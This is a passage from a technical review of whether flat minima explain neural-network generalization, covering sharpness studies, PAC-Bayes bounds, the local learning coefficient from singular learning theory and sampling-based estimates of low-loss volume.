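Andriushchenko and colleagues accounted for confidence by computing adaptive sharpness both in the usual way and after dividing each network's outputs by their standard deviation. With this division, multiplying all the outputs by a constant doesn't change the sharpness. They then tested in four settings whether sharpness ranked networks in the same order as test error.

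The first group was 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. When outputs were normalized, sharpness separated the networks trained with parts randomly switched off from the others, but this split did not match their test errors. Without normalization, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

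The next group consisted of CLIP, a model already trained on images and captions, and 71 copies of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not predict which networks had the lowest ImageNet error. On three test sets with different kinds of images, such as sketches, the flatter networks consistently did worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. A higher rate led to flatter networks, but it also changed more of the features that CLIP had learned from its much larger training set, and those features had helped it classify unfamiliar images.

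They also tested 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies, which differed only in their random seed, did equally well on ordinary test sentences but very differently on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. On one set of these, the error ranged from 45% to 95%, but its rank correlation with sharpness was never above 0.04, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

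Finally, they trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error, to address the objections that the earlier networks were too large or not close enough to a minimum. Among convolutional networks trained with the same augmentation settings, flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with normalized outputs and −0.36 without. For the transformers it was −0.68 without normalization, so sharper networks tended to do better. Sharpness was more closely related to the learning rate than to test error. Higher learning rates gave flatter networks, and this relationship was especially close among networks trained with the same augmentation.

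A simple regression model, in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, illustrates why no single measure of sharpness works everywhere. With a suitable rescaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Suppose two solutions fit the data, one with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first has lower average-case sharpness (1 against 2), but the second has lower worst-case sharpness (0.5 against 1). Average-case sharpness is the better guide if only a few inputs truly affect the output, and worst-case sharpness is better if many do. We would therefore have to know something about the true relationship before choosing a measure.

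### Adding a measure of complexity

Sharpness may predict performance better when combined with another quantity. Jiang and co-authors, cited by Cheng and colleagues, surveyed more than 10,000 networks and tested measures that combine sharpness and weight size in a single number. Two of these measures scored only 0.360 and 0.398, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the ranking by performance.

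Cheng and colleagues treat sharpness and complexity as separate quantities. When one of two networks is lower on both, they count how often it still has the larger gap between test and training loss, as in their comparison of perturbation sizes. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. They try four measures of sharpness with four of complexity, and include only networks that have reached a low training loss.

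The best results came from a measure of complexity based on the size of a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Combined with sharpness under large perturbations, it was wrong for 2.1% of pairs across four architectures, while the size of the weights was wrong for 29.9%. With different optimizers included as well, the rates were 6.6% and 27%. However, for a wide network without normalization layers, even this combination was wrong 31% of the time.

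These numbers look much better than those of Andriushchenko and colleagues, partly because they are for predicting the gap in loss. That gap depends on confidence, which is closely related to the size of the outputs. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. If we double its outputs, the probability falls to 0.012 and the loss rises to 4.4, although the predicted label is the same. A network with larger outputs has a larger loss on its mistakes even if it makes no more of them. The results are good evidence about loss on new data, but weaker evidence about which labels a network will get right.

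### What the theory guarantees

Dinh and colleagues used rescaling to construct sharp minima that perform well on new data, but left open whether flat minima do too. Vardhan and colleagues give a partial answer for two-layer networks with ReLU or similar activations. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian, that the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input, and that the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian.

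One class of networks fits the training data but does badly on new data because the hidden units respond to the wrong directions. Rescaling can make such a network flatter, but with ReLU and n training examples, its Hessian trace remains at least about √n times that of the flattest network that fits the data. For 10,000 examples, this is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Their second theorem says that every network within a constant factor of the minimum trace does well on new data, if the labels have little noise and the network can closely approximate the true function. It doesn't cover networks that are only moderately flat, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the flattest ones. The theorem doesn't contradict Wen and co-authors, because Vardhan and colleagues draw inputs from a continuous distribution, whereas Wen and co-authors use strings of +1s and −1s. Biases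 don't explain the difference, since Vardhan and colleagues can extend their results to networks that have them.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a guarantee for transformers that read strings of bits. The target is a sum of parity functions, each of which checks whether a particular group of bits contains an even number of 1s. They use a method called PAC-Bayes to bound the average loss on new data after random noise of standard deviation σ is added to every weight. The bound has two main terms. The first grows with σ² times the sharpness, and the second grows with the size of the weights divided by σ and shrinks with more training examples. Flatter minima tolerate more noise, so σ can be larger, which reduces the second term.

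Such a bound still holds after rescaling, but it can become too loose to be useful, because a badly unbalanced copy of the two-weight network, such as (10, 0.1), has both a larger trace and larger weights.

Lintilhac and Shaikh construct a suitable transformer by hand and calculate its sharpness and weight size, so they don't need to know the trained weights. They then assume that training finds a network with lower values of both. In their experiments, the trained network's values were lower by about two orders of magnitude. For ten parities of two bits each, in strings of 20 bits, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples, less than 1% of the roughly one million possible strings, but this version requires measuring one of its terms. The version derived entirely on paper needs about two billion examples, far more than there are strings.

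### Whether flatness is necessary

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, make the strongest recent case for flatness. They start with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later answers new examples correctly. They trained a small transformer for a million steps on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder. Relative flatness κ stayed high while the network was memorizing and fell sharply around the time it began to generalize.

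Since this timing could be a coincidence, they also changed the loss to reward a high κ, which pushes training toward sharp minima. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy stayed around 60%, compared with about 78% at best without the change. On a 100-class set of ImageNet photographs, it was 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered and κ on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

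A comparison experiment added a term to the loss function that suppressed neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier to represent all training images of a class in almost the same way. This did not affect accuracy, so the drop in accuracy in the main experiment was not simply an effect of adding any extra term to the loss function.

However, the intervention does not isolate flatness. Han and colleagues measure κ for the last layer, where it approaches zero as predictions become certain. Rewarding a high κ therefore also rewards uncertainty, and they acknowledge that the reward works against cross-entropy and is effective only while uncertainty is high. One of their theorems illustrates the problem by showing that κ falls to zero in a network with full neural collapse as its last-layer weights grow. Scaling up all those weights by the same factor mainly makes the network more confident.

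Even if flatness is necessary for good performance, there is probably no universal threshold that κ must stay below. The most accurate networks in Mason-Williams and colleagues' study had κ in the thousands, similar to the networks that Han and colleagues had forced to be sharp, though the two studies compute κ differently and their values are only roughly comparable. Han and colleagues describe flatness as "potentially necessary", and only if the features a network has learned are representative of new data and small changes to those features leave the correct label the same. They add that encouraging flatness beyond what ordinary training achieves does little to improve performance.

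### Where the studies agree

Among networks that share an architecture and a training recipe and fit the training data equally well, flatter ones often do better on new data. This holds for the convolutional networks studied by Andriushchenko and colleagues, within each augmentation setting, and for the unregularized networks studied by Mason-Williams and colleagues. It doesn't hold for vision transformers, or for copies of BERT that differ only in their random seed.

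When the training recipe also changes, sharpness mostly reflects the recipe. Augmentation makes a network more accurate but less certain on its training images, and the lower certainty raises its measured sharpness. A high learning rate makes a network flatter. This flatness coincides with better accuracy for some networks trained from scratch, but with worse accuracy on unfamiliar images for a fine-tuned CLIP model. Networks should therefore have the same training recipe, as well as equal training loss, before their sharpness is compared. No study here supports ranking networks from different sources by sharpness alone.

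### From test error to the chance of being found

Even a perfect correlation between flatness and test error would not show that training tends to end at flat minima. Suppose 100 training runs produce 90 sharp networks that all do badly on new data and 10 flat ones that all do well. Flatness then predicts test error perfectly, but training is nine times as likely to end at a sharp minimum. Conversely, if every run ends at an equally flat minimum, flatness can't correlate with test error, although training may strongly favor flat minima. Training can also lead to flat minima that perform badly. Fan and colleagues' networks trained on little data sat in large, flat regions but did badly on new images.

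Most of these studies also choose their networks in a way that hides how often training would find them. A grid of five learning rates and 18 radii contains each setting equally often by design. SAM and the reward for sharpness change the training process, so they show where altered training ends. Han and colleagues' experiment shows that training can reach sharp solutions with poor accuracy, and that ordinary training on the same data ends elsewhere. This is consistent with a preference for either flat minima or confident predictions.

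The 50 copies of BERT come closest to a sample of what one training procedure produces, since only the seed varied. But they all started from the same pretrained model, and random starting weights might lead to a different mix of solutions. Also, 50 runs can't show how likely training was to find a particular function if each function appears only once. To compare a function's frequency with its prior mass P(f), one needs networks small enough, or a list of test inputs short enough, that the same function comes up repeatedly.

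## Turning curvature into volume when some directions are flat

When the loss is quadratic and curves in every direction, the Hessian gives the volume of the region where the loss is below a chosen cutoff. A single flat direction makes the computed volume infinite, and real networks have many. One can handle this by adding a small curvature to every direction, counting the flat directions, or weighting the volume by the initialization distribution. Singular learning theory instead describes how fast the volume shrinks as the cutoff falls.

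### The volume of a quadratic bowl

Suppose a network has N weights and the Hessian at a minimum has eigenvalues h₁ to h_N, all positive. As with a single weight, the loss reaches the cutoff ε at a distance of √(2ε/hᵢ) along the i-th eigenvector, so the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with these half-widths. Its volume is their product times the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1, which is π^(N/2)/Γ(N/2 + 1). (The gamma function Γ extends the factorial, so Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole numbers k.) The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of the Hessian, so

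V = (2πε)^(N/2) / (Γ(N/2 + 1) · √det H).

Because the volume depends on the product of the curvatures, it can disagree with both the top eigenvalue and the trace about which of two minima is flatter:

| Curvatures | Largest | Sum | Product | Volume at ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 103 | 100 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 40 | 10,000 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first minimum is sharper by both usual measures, yet its low-loss region is ten times as large.

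The logarithm of the volume is a constant minus ½ Σ log hᵢ, so halving a curvature of 0.001 enlarges the region by the same factor as halving a curvature of 1,000, even though halving the smaller one hardly changes the trace. Small errors in the curvatures also accumulate. In a network with a million weights, overestimating every curvature by 1% makes the estimated volume too small by a factor of about 10²¹⁶¹.

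### Rescaling and the determinant

Rescaling two layers by α turns H into DHD, where the diagonal matrix D has n₁ entries of 1/α for the first layer and n₂ entries of α for the second. This multiplies det H by α to the power 2(n₂ − n₁), and therefore the volume by α to the power n₁ − n₂. If the layers have the same number of weights, the volume stays the same.

This invariance is of little use for ReLU networks because the formula never applies to them directly. Changing α continuously moves the weights along a curve of constant loss, so at least one eigenvalue is zero at every minimum (unless a whole layer is zero), which makes the determinant zero. The invariance is lost if we drop the zero eigenvalues and use the rest. In the two-weight network, for example, the nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), even though each layer has one weight.

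### Why the formula fails in real networks

An eigenvalue is zero if the loss stays exactly constant in that direction, as it does along the curve of minima in the two-weight network. It is also zero if the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, as w⁴ does near w = 0. The formula gives an infinite volume in both cases, even though the low-loss region has a finite width in that direction in the second case.

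Flat directions usually far outnumber curved ones. If a network with one output and a million weights fits 50,000 examples perfectly under squared loss, at least 950,000 of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero, because each example adds at most one curved direction.

### Adding a small curvature

The simplest fix replaces det H with det(H + cI), which adds a constant c to every eigenvalue. If training includes a weight penalty (c/2)‖w‖², H + cI is the true curvature of the loss with the penalty included, so the added term needs no further justification. Without a penalty, c is a choice about how wide to treat a flat direction as being. At ε = 0.005, a flat direction gets a half-width of 1 if c is 0.01 and 10 if c is 0.0001.

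The choice of c cancels out when both minima have the same number of flat directions and all their other curvatures are well above c. Otherwise it can determine which minimum has the larger volume. Suppose minimum A has curvatures 100 and 0, and minimum B has curvatures 1 and 1. With c = 1, A has about a fifth of B's volume. With c = 0.01, the two volumes are almost equal, and with c = 0.0001, A has ten times B's volume.

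Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the logarithm of det(H + cI) without building the Hessian. It runs the Lanczos method from several random vectors, uses the resulting small matrices to approximate the distribution of eigenvalues h, and averages log(h + c) over this distribution. The constant c has to be well above the method's resolution and larger than the magnitude of any negative eigenvalue. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) used the same method to get the curvature spectrum of every attention head and feedforward layer in the language model Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training.

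### Counting flat directions

Another proposal is to compare minima by how many zero eigenvalues they have. If r directions curve and the rest are exactly flat, the volume below a small loss cutoff ε, within any fixed distance of the minimum, is proportional to ε^(r/2). At a cutoff of 0.0001, having ten fewer curved directions makes ε^(r/2) larger by a factor of 10²⁰. Differences in curvature can outweigh this at a given cutoff, but not once the cutoff is small enough.

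Multiplying the nonzero eigenvalues and discarding the zeros does not work for comparing minima with different numbers of flat directions. This in effect gives every discarded direction a fixed width that depends on the units used for the weights.

Counting also requires a clear line between flat and curved directions, and Ji and colleagues found none in Pythia-1B. They computed the soft rank (see the section on invariant measures), which counts directions by comparing their curvature with a threshold. When they lowered the threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the count grew roughly fifteenfold, because the spectrum has no gap where the count could level off.

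### Weighting by the starting distribution

A reference measure with a finite total removes the infinity at its source. Suppose every weight starts as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The algebra is easiest with a soft cutoff, which gives each point the weight exp(−(L(w) − L(w*))/ε) instead of counting it as in or out. For a quadratic loss, the resulting volume is a product over the eigenvectors. Direction i contributes

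√(c/(hᵢ + c)) · exp(−½ (wᵢ²/σ²) · hᵢ/(hᵢ + c)), with c = ε/σ²,

where wᵢ is the minimum's coordinate along that eigenvector. A flat direction contributes a factor of exactly 1, since the data do not narrow it at all. A steep one contributes a small factor for its narrowness and another for its distance from the centre of the bell curve.

The formula also sets the added curvature c, which was arbitrary before. With ε = 0.005 and σ = 1, c is 0.005. Large networks often start with much smaller weights, and with σ = 0.02, c is 12.5. A direction with a curvature of 0.1 then loses 0.4% of its starting range. A million such directions together still shrink the volume by a factor of about 10¹⁷³⁰, so a volume estimate can't be based on just the few largest eigenvalues.

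This volume is finite, but the quadratic formula can still be inaccurate. In the two-weight network with σ = 1 and a hard cutoff of 0.005, the low-loss strip has a true probability of about 1.3%. The Hessian at (1, 1) gives 2.1% and the Hessian at (10, 0.1) gives 0.8%. Each calculation replaces the curved strip with a straight one of constant width, and the straight strips lie at different distances from the origin. Errors of this kind in many directions would multiply.

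### Why a change of coordinates leaves the volume alone

If J is the matrix of derivatives of the old weights with respect to the new coordinates, a small region of volume dw becomes one of volume dw/|det J|. The probability density is multiplied by |det J|, so the two factors cancel and the region keeps its probability. The factors also cancel when the quadratic formula is used to estimate volume. The Hessian becomes JᵀHJ, whose determinant is det H times (det J)², so the estimated volume is divided by |det J| while the density at the minimum is multiplied by it.

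For example, a weight drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 lands between 0.9 and 1.1 with probability about 0.048. In terms of s = ln w, the interval runs from −0.105 to 0.095, a width of 0.2. The converted density near s = 0 is about 0.24, so the probability is still about 0.048.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. Its central result here is a law for the volume near a minimum that holds even when the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. As the cutoff ε goes to zero,

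V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (earlier sections used λ for the strength of a weight penalty). The multiplicity m is a whole number, equal to 1 in simple cases, and C is a constant.

At a cutoff of 10⁻⁴, the low-loss region of the loss w² runs from −0.01 to 0.01, a width of 0.02, while that of w⁴ runs from −0.1 to 0.1, a width of 0.2. Lowering the cutoff to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the first width by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. For a cutoff ε, the widths are proportional to ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), so the coefficients are ½ and ¼.

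When the loss curves in all N directions, λ is N/2 and we recover the quadratic formula, with the determinant inside C. An exactly flat direction adds nothing to the coefficient. In the two-weight network, λ is ½ at every minimum because one direction curves and the other is flat. The logarithm appears where surfaces of minima cross. For the loss a²b², the minima are the two axes, and the coefficient at the origin is ½ with a multiplicity of 2. Within the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the low-loss region at ε = 0.0001 has an area of about 0.22, which is a few times larger than it would be without the logarithmic growth near the crossing.

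When m is 1, halving a small cutoff multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so the coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the region. This extends Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument to minima where curvature alone does not determine the region's volume.

### Why the exponent does not depend on coordinates

Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Such a change scales the volume of small regions by |det J|, which stays between two positive constants near the minimum, so it can affect C but not the exponent. The volume at a fixed cutoff does depend on the coordinates. For the loss w², using the coordinate u = w/10 shrinks the width at ε = 0.0001 from 0.02 to 0.002, but λ remains ½.

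Rescaling a ReLU network also leaves the coefficient unchanged, because the rescaling is a smooth, invertible map that preserves the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines the local volume with a prior distribution instead of the uniform measure. This changes only C, not the coefficient, as long as the prior's density is smooth and positive at the minimum.

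The coefficient depends on how a model represents its functions. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes the identity near w = 1, with a coefficient of ½, and the lookup table near w = 0, with a coefficient of 1/16. If the squared difference between f₁ and f₂ averages 1, then at a cutoff of 0.0001 about 56% of the interval fits the lookup table and 0.13% fits the identity. A low coefficient means that a function is easy for this model to specify, but the function may not be simple in any other sense.

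### From volume to Bayesian probability

The coefficient's main use in statistics is to predict where a Bayesian posterior concentrates. Let Lₙ(w) be the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to n training labels, and let φ be the prior. The posterior probability of a region B around a minimum is proportional to the integral of exp(−nLₙ(w))φ(w) over B. Minus the logarithm of this integral is the region's free energy, and for large n

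F ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

up to a term that stays bounded. The second term comes from the volume law. The factor exp(−nLₙ) strongly suppresses weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n, so the integral behaves like a volume with the cutoff 1/n, and −log V(1/n) is about λ log n.

Suppose two minima fit equally well and have coefficients of 50 and 60. With 10,000 examples, the formula favours the first by a factor of 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰. *Patterning* (2026) calls this "internal model selection", because the posterior favours one solution over another within a single model, much as a statistician chooses between models.

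As n grows, the posterior eventually favors the minimum with the lower loss, even if its coefficient is higher. Suppose the minimum with the higher coefficient has a loss that is lower by 0.01. At n = 1,000, its advantage in fit is 10, which is less than its extra complexity penalty of 69. At n = 10,000, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 92, so the posterior switches to the more complex solution.

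The older approximation that Smith and Le used has (N/2) log n + ½ log det H in place of the terms with λ and m. Lau and colleagues point out that log det H is undefined for neural networks, although the approximation can still be fixed for the mildest kind of flatness.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For most networks nobody can calculate λ. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value for models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) offers only upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate it. They sample weights near w* with a probability proportional to

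exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where β is 1/log n and γ sets the strength of a pull toward w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

A one-parameter example without the pull shows why this works. If the loss is w², its average under the density proportional to exp(−nβw²) is 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives ½. If the loss is w⁴, its average under the density proportional to exp(−nβw⁴) is 1/(4nβ), and the result is ¼.

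The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch, pulls them toward w* and adds random noise. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the sampler becomes numerically unstable and can diverge. They recommend running it until the sampled loss stops rising and discarding all earlier samples. A negative estimate means that the sampler has reached points with lower loss than w*. A stronger pull can prevent this, but it can also outweigh the effect of the loss on the samples, so they suggest a pull strength γ between 1 and 10.

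### How far to trust the estimates

Deep linear networks multiply the input by several matrices with no nonlinearity between them. They are the main test for estimates of the local learning coefficient because an exact formula gives the true value. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that the estimates matched the theoretical values in such networks with up to 100 million weights. In a small ReLU network, the estimate did not change under rescaling, as long as the sampler adjusted its step size for each weight.

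In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared five samplers on weights they had generated so that they could calculate the coefficient at each one. This was a stricter test than earlier comparisons, which used the smallest coefficient among all the minima, a value that is only a lower bound for the coefficient at the minimum being measured. Plain SGLD was accurate only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. It underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate minima, while two samplers with adaptive step sizes overestimated it at less degenerate ones. No theorem guarantees that any of these samplers converges on deep linear networks, because their gradients can grow faster than the existing proofs allow.

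The largest applications are to language models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200 GPU. Ji and colleagues also mention work that applied this or related methods to a reward model with 9 billion weights.

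The settings for the largest models are far from those that worked on deep linear networks:

| Setting | Lau and colleagues, linear networks of about 100 million weights | Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | about 72,000 | 30 |
| Pull γ | 1 | 300 |
| Sampling steps | 50,000 | 4 runs of 100 |
| γ/(nβ) | 0.000014 | 10 |

The last row matters because, for a quadratic loss, the estimator returns

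½ Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + γ/(nβ)),

which is half the soft rank, with γ/(nβ) as the threshold. At a threshold of 10, the formula gives 0.08 for the two-weight network at (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), although the true coefficient is ½ at both. At a threshold of 0.000014 it gives 0.50 at both. The invariance therefore belongs to the coefficient, and an estimate can lose it.

Urdshals and colleagues report that they could not get stable estimates at the theoretically justified temperature, and that the temperature they chose affects the results. Their estimates of λ are only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, which they list among the method's serious problems. If λ were 500 for a billion weights, halving the cutoff would require less than a millionth of a bit more per weight. Because of these problems, they compare only checkpoints of the same model, with the same settings.

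As an independent check, they rounded each model's weights to a grid and found the smallest number of grid values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98). This suggests that the estimates track a real property of the models, but the evidence is weaker than the R² implies because both quantities generally rise during training. The check also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

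Ji and colleagues found that samplers with standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they pulled the samples back toward the original weights strongly enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull. So they sampled from a region where the predictions barely changed. There, the fourth-order part of the loss changed the curvature-based estimate by only about 0.03% in a typical case. In this model, the local estimate is therefore almost entirely a soft count of curved directions, and the theory's treatment of losses like w⁴ hardly matters in a region that small. The result covers one model and one bracket-matching task, with each component perturbed separately.

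### What an exponent leaves out

The coefficient ranks volumes reliably only when the cutoff is small enough, and how small depends on the constant C. The loss 10,000w⁴ has a coefficient of ¼ and w² has a coefficient of ½, so the region for 10,000w⁴ is larger once the cutoff is small enough. But at a cutoff of 0.01, its width is 0.06, compared with 0.2 for w². The widths are equal at a cutoff of 0.0001, and the loss with the lower coefficient has the larger volume only below that cutoff.

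Two solutions can have the same coefficient but very different volumes. For example, the two solutions with 100 independent weights in the section on adaptive sharpness both have a coefficient of 50, but random starting weights are about 10¹⁷⁸ times as likely to land near one as near the other. The size of the curvatures and the starting distribution affect only C.

The theory also concerns the average loss over all possible data, whereas training uses only a sample. In the small network whose single training example leaves the slope at negative inputs free, every value of that slope minimizes the training loss. If new data include negative inputs, only one value minimizes the average loss, and the coefficient is undefined for the others. The estimator uses the training loss and returns a number for every value of the slope. The proofs also assume that the loss is analytic, meaning that a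 power series describes it near each point, but the output of a ReLU network is not analytic in its weights.

The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning, but Lau and colleagues suspect that SGD also favours low coefficients. In their experiments on an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the coefficient and better test accuracy. These settings all increase the noise in training, so the experiments don't show that SGD responds to volume. Testing that requires estimating the volume at a realistic cutoff and under the starting distribution, which researchers can do by sampling around the trained network.

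## Estimating volume by sampling around a trained network

One can estimate a region's volume by moving away from the trained weights in random directions and measuring the distance at which the loss crosses the cutoff. Unlike a calculation from curvature, this method does not require the Hessian or assume that the loss is quadratic. In a large network, however, the estimate is almost always far too small, and the error can be large enough to make the wrong one of two networks appear to have the larger volume.

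### Measuring distances in random directions

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used this method to explain why training avoids solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction in weight space, with all directions equally likely.
2. Move along it from the trained weights and find the distance r at which the loss reaches the cutoff, which they set to 0.1.
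3. Repeat this for many directions (they used 3,000) and average rᴺ, where N is the number of weights.
4. Multiply the average by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1.

In two dimensions, a thin wedge of length r has an area proportional to r², so the area of the region is π times the average of r². In N dimensions, its volume is proportional to rᴺ. The method counts only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region.

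To get bad solutions for comparison, Huang and colleagues "poisoned" the training by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on extra examples. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained classifier got 97.1% of test images right and a poisoned one got 28.2%, although both classified every training image correctly. They estimated that the regions around the good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around the bad ones.

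A small difference in width is enough to produce such a gap. Huang and colleagues trained a version of the same architecture, with about 270,000 weights, on other images. With that many weights, a region that is 9% wider in every direction has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

### Why the estimate is almost always too small

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that if we repeated the procedure endlessly, the average result would be the true volume of the region that straight lines from the trained network can reach. But almost all of that average comes from a few very rare directions in which the region extends very far, and an actual sample will not include them.

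Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and its low-loss region is an ellipsoid with a half-width of 1 in 500 directions and 100 in the other 500. Its volume is 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, times that of the unit ball. A random direction has about half of its squared length in the narrow directions, so it leaves the region at a distance of about 1.41. Raising that distance to the power 1,000 gives a volume estimate of about 10¹⁵⁰ unit balls, which is 850 orders of magnitude too small. Nearly all of the volume lies in directions that have only about a ten-thousandth of their squared length in the narrow directions. The boundary is about 70 away in those directions, but the chance of drawing one is roughly 1 in 10⁸⁵⁰.

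For a quadratic loss, the curvature along a random direction is usually close to the average over all directions. The typical distance therefore depends on the trace of the Hessian, while the true volume depends on its determinant, so the method can rank two regions in the wrong order. If a second region has a half-width of 3 in all 1,000 directions, every sample gives its exact volume, 10⁴⁷⁷ times that of the unit ball. The method would then rank the second region 327 orders of magnitude above the first, although the first is actually 523 orders of magnitude larger.

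Taking more samples hardly helps. Fan and colleagues found the same trends with 50 directions as with 500, and concluded that their comparisons were reliable. The matching trends show that random variation between samples was not the problem, but they do not rule out an error that affects all the samples alike, as in the example.

### Sampling flatter directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling long directions more often. They multiply each random unit vector u by a matrix P with determinant 1, which stretches it along the flatter directions. They then measure the distance r along the new vector v = Pu and average rᴺ/‖v‖ᴺ instead of rᴺ. Dividing by ‖v‖ᴺ corrects for the more frequent sampling, so the estimate remains unbiased.

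In the example with half-widths of 1 and 100, the ideal matrix multiplies the narrow directions by 0.1 and the wide ones by 10. Then r/‖v‖ is exactly 10 for every draw, and a single sample gives the correct 10¹⁰⁰⁰. More generally, if the region is an ellipsoid and the loss is quadratic, the ideal matrix is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian.

The best of several matrices is usually the one that gives the largest estimate, because when two matrices give very different estimates for the same region, the larger is almost certainly closer to the true volume. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true volume, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ. An overestimate of 100 orders of magnitude is therefore practically impossible, but underestimates of thousands of orders of magnitude are normal.

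The rule does not apply to comparisons between networks, because a matrix may suit one network's region better than another's and so raise its estimate more. Scherlis and Belrose therefore also report the estimates without a matrix.

They tested several matrices on a network with 4,810 weights that classifies handwritten digits. The diagonal of the Hessian and two approximations to it gave much larger estimates than plain sampling. One of the approximations uses the running average of squared gradients that the optimizer Adam already stores, so it works for networks of any size. The full Hessian, which would be perfect for an ellipsoid, was hardly better than no matrix.

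Scherlis and Belrose find this surprising. They suggest that the flattest directions at the trained weights may not line up exactly with the longest directions of the region, but say this doesn't explain why using only the diagonal helps so much. The result suggests that the region was far from the ellipsoid that the full Hessian describes, which is a reason for caution about volume formulas based on curvature.

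### Choosing the criterion, the measure and the cutoff

Huang and colleagues define the region by the training loss. Scherlis and Belrose instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the perturbed network's predicted probabilities differ from the original's. They average it over a set of inputs and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a prediction with two possible labels, changing a probability from 90% to about 85% gives a divergence of roughly 0.01 nats.

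The KL divergence needs no correct labels and is always zero at the starting point, so the method also works for a network that has not reached a minimum. The method also excludes weights that fit the training data equally well but behave differently on the chosen inputs. The measured volume is therefore closer to a local part of the prior mass P(f) than to the size of a low-loss region. Scherlis and Belrose argue that results for one kind of volume should carry over to the other, because the Hessian of the loss is closely related to that of the KL divergence. But this argument relies on curvature, and their own test suggests that curvature is a poor guide to the region's shape.

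Scherlis and Belrose's second change is to the reference measure. Several pixels were blank in all the digit images they used for measurement, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the outputs. Each such weight makes the volume infinite under the uniform measure. They therefore weight every point by the probability density of the starting weights, which turns the volume into a probability. Along each direction, they replace rᴺ with the integral of that density times the distance to the power N − 1.

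They also varied the cutoff for two larger networks. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated volume was roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power N/2. N/2 is the exponent for a quadratic bowl and the largest possible value of the local learning coefficient. An image classifier with 3.4 million weights gave a similar result for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Scherlis and Belrose attribute the high exponent to their use of the KL divergence or of the starting distribution.

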